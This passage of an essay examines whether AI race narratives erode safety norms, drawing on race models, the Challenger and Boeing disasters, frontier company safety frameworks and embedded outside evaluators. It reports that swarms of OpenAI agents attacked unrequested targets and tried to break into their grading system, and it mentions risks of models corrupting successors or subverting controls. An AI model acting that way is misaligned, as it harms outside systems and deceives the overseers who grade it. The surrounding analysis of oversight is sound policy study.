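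Later models have changed parts of this result. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states can each use a technology now or wait until they understand its dangers better. In this model, a close race is not always the most dangerous. If the states are bitter enemies and the one behind is fairly capable, the state that is behind cuts corners to gamble on winning, and the risk falls if it catches up. If enmity is moderate or the state behind is weak, that state holds back, and the risk rises if it catches up. Making a technology somewhat safer can also increase the total risk, because states then dare to use more powerful versions, but past a certain level of safety, further improvements reduce the risk.

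Whether information makes a race more dangerous also depends on a model's assumptions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge, because some rivals discover that they are far apart and compete less. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a new model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The models' results are more consistent on enmity. Stafford and colleagues found that greater enmity either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged. If emergency framing makes a rival's success look worse, all these models predict less safety, even among people who estimate the technical danger correctly.

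In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put 338 people into a race of this sort. In each round, paired players chose Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

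The two researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful, but the 60 and 90 per cent groups did not differ significantly. Players' attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either. The opponent's last move did predict them, and a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had chosen it.

The finding about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but the result was barely significant and disappeared in one version of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, a lead had the opposite effect. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. Everyone in the experiment was racing, so it can't show that people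 are less careful in a race than when working alone. Each player's risky choices also endangered only that player's own winnings.

### Disasters without an enemy

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through it. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C) because cold stiffened the rubber. NASA managers challenged their evidence, Thiokol's managers reversed the advice, and the shuttle took off in near-freezing weather.

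The sociologist Diane Vaughan found in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had largely followed NASA's rules, though many people had concluded that they knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. She attributed the accident to the "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a departure from what they expected because they have lived with it before.

The shuttle's designers had expected no hot gas to reach the O-rings. When the second flight, in 1981, came back with a damaged ring, engineers investigated, calculated that a ring could lose more material than that and still seal, and formally accepted the risk. That decision became the standard for judging the next damaged ring. By 1985 most flights were returning with some damage, and the engineers had a documented reason for accepting it each time.

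Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The fleet eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

Several of the proposed causes were present in the decision to launch Challenger. NASA had promised more flights than it could easily deliver, Thiokol depended on its NASA contract, and the officials who gave final approval never heard about the engineers' objection. But no enemy stood to gain from a delay. Although the shuttle programme was part of the Cold War and sometimes carried military satellites, this flight carried a schoolteacher and a communications satellite. Tolerance of risk can therefore rise without an emergency.

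Vaughan describes a slow drift that requires many repetitions without a disaster. This fits Slotin's confidence in an experiment he had done many times, and perhaps Hanford's unchanged pace in the autumn of 1945. It does not fit sudden decisions such as Truman's approval of the Nevada test site or Bethe's return to work on the hydrogen bomb, which the Korean War explains better.

NASA repeated the drift even after learning about it. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the damage destroyed the shuttle on its return two weeks later, killing another crew of seven. Foam had fallen off on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The investigating board, whose staff Vaughan joined, found the same pattern as in 1986.

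Commercial competition can also make people accept more risk, without a national emergency. In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to a more efficient Airbus and hurried to update its 737 airliner. The new model had software that could push the nose down on the signal of a single sensor, and Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manuals. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its employees had misled the American regulator about the software, though a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

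## Is the race narrative changing AI safety norms?

Boeing hurried its 737 update to win back airline orders. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models, are in the same kind of commercial race, and politicians tell them that they are also in a national race with China. Both races reward speed, so the fact that a company relaxed a safety rule doesn't show which race caused the change. The reasons people gave at the time help identify the cause, as they did for Hanford and the hydrogen bomb.

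### Rules that depend on rivals

Most frontier AI companies now publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These frameworks rarely give probabilities, so nobody can compare them directly with the 1957 limits on accidental detonation. But they have dates, and several companies have stated how their rivals' behaviour would affect their own.

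| Date | Company | What the company wrote about rivals |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI | It would stop competing and help if a safety-conscious rival came close to building human-level AI first |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | It might loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
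| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Whether it adopts its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | It can't commit alone to the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry |

OpenAI's 2018 promise was in its charter, a statement of principles, and none of these companies had a safety framework before 2023. So over this period the companies wrote more rules but made them depend more on what competitors did.

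As conditions of its 2025 clause, OpenAI promised to confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and check that the change did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm." Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to human survival.

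The promise about overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because small increases add up. Suppose a rival's unprotected system creates a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and each company that then relaxes its rules adds half a percentage point. Each could reasonably call its own contribution small, but ten of them would double the risk to 10 per cent. Carl Walske had to solve the same problem of accumulating risk for a stockpile of warheads that were each fairly safe.

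### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had made the firmest commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (GovAI) explains that the company promised in 2023 to pause developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

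Anthropic attributed the change to a "collective action problem". If one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. One executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. But the company also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the limit because it expected a rival to force it to, much as Truman approved the hydrogen bomb after hearing only that the Russians could build one.

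Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons, and only the first comes from the race narrative. The first was that Washington now put competitiveness and economic growth ahead of safety, so the company could not expect government rules to bind its rivals. The second was that tests for dangerous abilities had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials were out of date by the time they finished, because stronger models had appeared. The third was that some of the planned safeguards might be impossible for one company. A RAND study had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

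Anthropic had also met its earlier, less demanding requirements alone and at reasonable cost. It admitted that it could have kept the old policy in name by defining the next safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy. Instead, it rewrote the policy openly, which is better than the AEC's habit of circulating consent rules that few researchers saw.

In the break-even formula, a race narrative raises *q* or *R*, the value of getting ahead. The collective-action argument instead lowers *p*, the extra danger from going ahead, by assuming that others will create the danger anyway. Hans Bethe used a similar argument when he joined the hydrogen bomb project. The AI version is open to the same objection, because every company can make the argument, and if they all do, none of them is the careful developer.

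The 2026 policy still constrains Anthropic in some situations. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will do the same, delaying if necessary. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a comparable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do as well, but won't necessarily delay. It does not promise to delay when careless rivals are close behind, which is when it would lose the most by pausing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model predicts this, since a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows when its rivals' strength is public.

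Anthropic had already narrowed one requirement for a different reason. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard, it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from that standard. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers at that stage didn't depend on theft. The judgement may have been sound, but it resembles how NASA's engineers, when they found damage to the shuttle's O-rings, redefined how much was acceptable. By late May 2026, according to its own list of versions, the company had revised the new policy three more times.

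### Speed as national security

American officials have been much blunter than the companies. In a strategy dated 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, told its leaders to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its makers and users intend. In a speech three days later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress", according to Air University. He listed contracting, data sharing, and testing and evaluation among the barriers. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that a new board can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI unless Congress has written it into law.

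The 1957 officers also proposed a wartime standard for weapons in peacetime, but they specified that it allowed ten times as much risk. The 2026 strategy ranks one danger above another without estimating either. Its wording is the clearest recent case of emergency framing used to justify more risk. Whether behaviour changed depends on which tests the board has waived, and most of the systems involved, such as chatbots for office work, could not cause a catastrophe.

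Race talk has also accompanied the removal of civilian rules. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI, which had required companies to give the government the results of safety tests on their most powerful models. Just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a surprisingly strong model, David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. But Sacks was defending a decision the Republican Party had already made. Its platform had promised the repeal six months earlier, mainly on the grounds that the order held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas.

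Governments that believe they are in an AI race may still pay for safety testing, especially of a rival's products. In 2025 the British and American governments renamed the institutes they had set up to test AI models for dangers. In February Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not address bias or free speech. It kept studying how AI systems might escape human control, and in July it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Critics of the AEC had made almost the opposite complaint. One of the center's first big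 publications was an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which found them much easier to hijack than American ones.

In September 2026, a reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and added, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026)). He said "negative forces" were warning of things that wouldn't happen. The speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, accepted the need for some guardrails, but said that losing the edge to China "would be a national security threat." In the Copenhagen School's terms, Johnson was making a securitizing move to protect the US lead. The day after his remarks in Ireland, Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood's *Trump Says the Only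 AI Guardrail Needed* (2026)).

Two weeks later, Trump did get OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to sign a one-page accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Trump called it "morally binding", and it leaves room for future laws. Compared with January's memorandum, it is a small step towards caution, though it sets no limit that would require anyone to stop.

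### Warnings from inside the companies

According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day the companies signed the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The story broke while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was giving a speech presenting products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding. The product launches and fundraising would give it commercial reasons to hurry, whatever it believes about China. But Altman also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

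If the public learns of such warnings only from a newspaper, months later, that is a form of concealment. But Anthropic has hidden less than the AEC, which concealed a danger to keep public support for its work. Anthropic's 2026 policy requires it to publish a report, with some parts redacted, every three to six months on any internal model it uses for large-scale autonomous research. The company also promised not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. It has raised money while publicizing the danger of its technology. In its leaked stock-market prospectus, it warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

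### A company slows down

The best evidence against the claim that race talk has reduced caution comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has also done much to spread the race narrative. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, called for the whole industry to slow the improvement of its models.

Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation, which had sharply sped up progress since the summer. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed first giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic would do at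 once, then setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally reaching whatever agreement was possible with authoritarian governments.

The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, endorsed Amodei's essay. This is unusual in the history of technological races, since no director of Los Alamos publicly asked for the work to slow. But Amodei also wanted Washington to bar sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). He wanted a pause short enough to leave the American lead intact. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, called the plan a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks that tying safety to export controls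 has made Chinese officials reluctant to discuss either (The News International, *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?*, 2026). If he is right, linking the two made a joint slowdown harder to reach.

Support for a common speed limit on AI development can also be read as commercially motivated. Such a limit tends to suit whoever is ahead, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was already beating OpenAI and preparing to sell shares. Karpf granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine but objected to letting the industry regulate itself.

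In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. He also announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

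Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By those figures, the delay used up between a ninth and a quarter of the lead over China. A company can delay for less time than its lead without letting the rival win, so *q* for that period is close to zero, and the race with China gives no reason to skip safety work during it. Because the gap between American companies is smaller, commercial rivals at home would overtake Anthropic well before China did.

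Amodei gives China more weight when he explains why he won't go further. He wrote that a full pause was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) starts from the same short American lead but reaches a different conclusion. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower work, far longer than any American lead would allow. He therefore wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at a deal with China. If that failed, he thinks the United States should go on as slowly as it could without losing. His group's median estimate was that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. The delay shows that a leading company will slow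 down for safety, but it is weak evidence that the industry has changed course.

### Emergency language on the side of caution

Governments can also use emergency powers to make AI developers more careful. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, relied partly on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War law, to make companies disclose safety tests. The government had used other emergency powers from that war to keep inventions secret for decades.

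Emergency framing can encourage caution as well as recklessness, because it justifies setting ordinary rules aside to protect whatever the speaker thinks is under threat. The 2025 restrictions on germ research treated the research itself as the danger. People who want to slow AI down argue the same way about AI, but have had less success so far. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) described Congress as divided and inactive on AI, and expected no significant safety law before a major incident.

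Emergency framing meant to prevent an AI catastrophe can also raise people's tolerance for a different catastrophe. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that the United States should accept some risk of nuclear conflict rather than let unchecked AI training go ahead abroad. If uncontrolled AI would kill everyone, even a substantial chance of nuclear war looks acceptable by comparison, just as a dangerous experiment can look acceptable to people who fear losing a race.

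### Has race talk weakened proven limits?

Khlaaf and Myers West make the fullest case that the race narrative has changed AI safety norms. They argue that, with no public limit on AI risk, companies have been free to practice "safety revisionism". Engineers in aviation or nuclear power use "safety" to mean that a system won't harm its surroundings, and a "safety case" is an argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West say AI companies have borrowed these terms but changed their meaning, so a chatbot can appear to have passed the kind of examination that a reactor's control system has to pass.

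They are mostly concerned with the military, whose written standards for hazards and acceptable risk often influence civilian ones. If the Pentagon accepts unproven AI models because China might adopt them first, hospitals and power companies may later accept them too. Haste might also leave the United States weaker against China, since a rival could exploit an unreliable or insecure system. In the formula, *q* would then be negative. The January 2026 strategy, published after they wrote, closely fits their prediction.

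Khlaaf and Myers West also object that race logic, in the name of defending democracy, pushes the United States towards counting harm as autocracies do. Chauncey Starr, the engineer who proposed public limits on nuclear risk, observed that autocracies and armies tend to count the total harm to society, while democracies also give extra weight to harm concentrated on individuals.

The history is the weaker part of their argument. They say that American safety thresholds came largely from broad democratic deliberation. That is fair for civilian reactors, but a few officers and engineers working in secret set the limits on accidental nuclear explosions, and Walske tightened them without consulting the public. AI companies also had no agreed threshold to discard. The closest thing to one was a voluntary promise like Anthropic's, which the company later withdrew.

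Khlaaf and Myers West also treat talk of existential risk, like the race, as a cause of haste. Some people have cited this risk to argue that responsible developers must build powerful AI first. But Amodei and Lifland cite it as a reason to slow down, and the events of 2026 make it harder to dismiss such dangers as speculative.

Others think losing the race is the greater danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake." Amodei fears that an authoritarian government with the best AI would use it for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, backed Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins. The argument is serious because a careful developer that stops cannot control a careless one that continues, and the Soviet Union's secret germ weapons show that a rival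 may cheat on an agreement.

Still, the race argument depends on a chain of events that its supporters seldom spell out. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities count as a lead, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. Critics of the hydrogen bomb raised a similar question in 1949, when they asked what the new weapon would add, and Truman never answered it.

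### Who promoted the race, and is China running it?

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's government announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how companies used the announcement. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. According to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI is AI that can match people at most mental work) and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch."

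After that, more groups invoked the race with China. Defence contractors cited China to win a larger military AI budget, and the Pentagon's request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Opponents of a Californian bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI", though Governor Gavin Newsom gave other reasons when he vetoed it. In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration, in support of proposals that included looser copyright rules. The Biden administration also believed in the race, but it responded by cutting off China's supply of advanced chips, a policy Nvidia opposed because it wanted to sell them.

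A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false, just as Ovchinnikov's wish for better laboratories did not settle whether the Americans had germ weapons. The article's author is also writing an academic paper against the race narrative with three colleagues, but the article's evidence about China is specific. The government's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, is meant to spread applications through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 refers only to exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence". Beijing has made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a state AGI project would probably need to do. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

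The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, nevertheless describes an accelerating race between two superpowers that each see AI as critical to the contest for supremacy. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Chinese companies plainly compete with American ones. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they are pursuing AGI, and by Amodei's figures their models are often less than a year behind. There is much less evidence of a Chinese state programme to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate everyone else. Unlike the Manhattan Project's rival, which was not building a bomb, China is a real competitor, so *w* is well above zero. But China may be competing for something less decisive than the prize that would justify a large risk.

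American talk of a race may also be making it more real. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published a plan that opened by declaring a race for "global dominance in AI". A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared in Washington with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for cooperation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

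The US and Chinese governments agreed to an official dialogue on AI after Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in 2026, and Xi's visit to Washington that September led to a hotline for reporting incidents. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had nearly led to war, but they went on building missiles for decades. Missiles were easier to monitor than AI models are. By 1961 satellites could count Soviet launchers, which showed that the missile gap did not exist. A satellite can find a data centre, but it can't show which model is running inside or how much stronger that model is than the ones its owner has released.

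## Which lessons carry over to AI, and which safeguards do they favour?

Historical lessons about who may read a safety report might carry over to AI, but those that depend on counting a rival's missile launchers don't. Each lesson needs checking for whether it applies to AI before anyone bases a rule on it.

### What the nuclear comparison is good for

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such comparisons are misdirecting policy. She thinks the US government needs space and time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, and a crash programme would leave it little of either.

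Gibbons does find the comparison useful as a warning about putting too much power in one person's hands. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and she argues that the heads of frontier AI companies also decide alone to release models that could eventually harm millions of people, though less directly, through malicious use. Some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch. A company chief answers to a board, but that may not be much of a check. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within a week.

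Hatz argues that most of the works in her review use nuclear history in ways that don't require AI to closely resemble nuclear weapons, in answer to the many critics who say the two are too different to compare. The works borrow concepts, look for approaches that failed, or use past proposals to show that ambitious ones can get a hearing. She also considers it a lesson to find that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

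That defence is somewhat weak, because almost any history can supply warnings and ideas. A stricter test is whether the cause of a past failure is also present in AI. The AEC hid hazards because the officials who would have been embarrassed by them also controlled the documents. An AI company that decides what outsiders may publish about it has the same conflict of interest.

### Four differences and which way they cut

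The first difference is that private companies are building AI, whereas governments built the bomb. Washington could have ended the Manhattan Project with one order, but AI companies are racing one another as well as China. Proof that China had stopped would therefore remove less of the pressure than the papers from Strasbourg should have removed in 1944. However, AI researchers can move to another employer, and unlike Rotblat, they can usually say why.

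AI is also a general technology, so it promises benefits in medicine, science and ordinary work that a warhead does not. This raises *B* in the break-even formula, so a developer can justify some risk even without a rival. But a general technology also makes one decisive victory harder to picture, which lowers *R*. Hatz finds that this is why scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI as a whole, though they accept that military uses could produce one.

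Wide public use should make dangers harder to hide, because anyone can try a released model and report its faults, whereas nobody outside the weapons programme could examine a warhead. But companies use their newest models internally first. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that some of the worst risks may arise at that stage, for example if a model tried to corrupt its successor. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, says that checks on the finished model could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

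The last difference is the clearest reason for caution. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could overestimate every unknown and still show that a fire in the air would die out. There is no accepted calculation of that kind for AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. It reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to combine it.

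Arms control is harder to verify for AI than it was for missiles. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that AI has no equivalent test. Methods for reading a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to convince all the experts.

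AI risk is therefore more like the dispute over bird flu experiments than the question of whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere. In the bird flu dispute, the two sides' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of millions. When the probability of catastrophe is this uncertain, people in a hurry can choose the lowest estimate. The safeguards these cases support mostly limit people's freedom to do that.

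### Thresholds written before the emergency

The doctors at Trinity set their fallout limits for that one test, and the limits were far looser than those for plant workers. Carl Walske wrote his limits for all future warheads, under no particular deadline. People who set a threshold early have less reason to adjust it to get the answer they need.

Somebody still has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that a company should honour a threshold even when it thinks a particular crossing shouldn't count, because people rushing to release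 a model will always find reasons to discount it (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*). He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones, but he wants the bar for doing so to be much higher when a decision is pending.

One way to apply this would be to let a loosened threshold take effect only from the next model, so that nobody could rewrite the rule to let the current one through. A company could still drop a limit long before it became inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. AI also changes so fast that a threshold can become meaningless within a year, so companies need some way to replace it.

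### A date for checking on the rival

At Los Alamos no one had the job of asking whether Germany was still racing, and the Alsos mission's answer changed little there. A scheduled review, perhaps every six months and before each new generation of models, would make an AI project ask the same question about its rivals. People who don't run the project would write down their estimates of *w*, *q* and *R* and give them to both staff and leaders.

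A useful review of the AI race would assess how far behind the best Chinese models are, whether Beijing is gathering computing power for a state project, and what a lead of a few months would let its holder do. Part of the evidence is public because Chinese companies release many of their models.

Reviewers can still be wrong, as the official estimates behind the missile gap were. Reviewers who depend on the project's budget will also find it easier to see a rival. China is a real competitor, so an honest review might conclude that the danger had grown and that more risk was acceptable. People worried about China would have no reason to trust reviewers who could never reach that conclusion.

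### Outsiders who can look inside

The AEC's errors about milk and fish, and Kent's correction of the Brookhaven report, are both reasons to let outsiders see the evidence. In late 2026, AI companies began letting some outside evaluators work in their offices.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that the company can't veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic says it can't publish all its safety evidence because some of it would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

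A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. Apollo Research and Transluce published their own terms, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* respectively. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the other two arrangements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

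| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no payment; OpenAI approves the staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Sets its own priorities within that run |
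| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

The most useful part of these agreements is the evaluators' right to explain the limits on their work. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but Apollo may tell readers how the removals affect those conclusions. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which hears disputes that the staff can't settle.

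Altman said in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce states that its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

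Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models Apollo Research worries about most. If Transluce found a serious danger in one, it could tell the board committee but not the public. The AEC handled its report on the *Lucky Dragon*'s crew in much the same way.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is an early test of how much outsiders can publish. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That fear is reasonable in a race, since helping careless rivals go faster could increase the danger. But the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgement. Readers do know how much they are missing, because METR could disclose the redactions and list the important evidence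 it could not discuss.

SE Gyges doubts that METR deserves that trust, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is too small, too close to Anthropic socially, and without any power that Anthropic can't take back. METR itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and is funded by donations, though companies have given it access to their models and free use of them (METR).

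The point about power is harder to answer. Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't tell its supervisors to leave, and only a law could give AI evaluators the same standing. Until then, the arrangement depends on the company's goodwill, and nobody knows whether that would survive a finding that threatened a very profitable release.

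### Reasons for secrecy, and a date when it ends

AEC officials classified papers because they feared lawsuits. Under President Obama's Executive Order 13526 (2009), officials may not classify information to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. Private companies follow no such rule, and competition is an ordinary reason for them to keep secrets. Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI come closest to the government's rule, since OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

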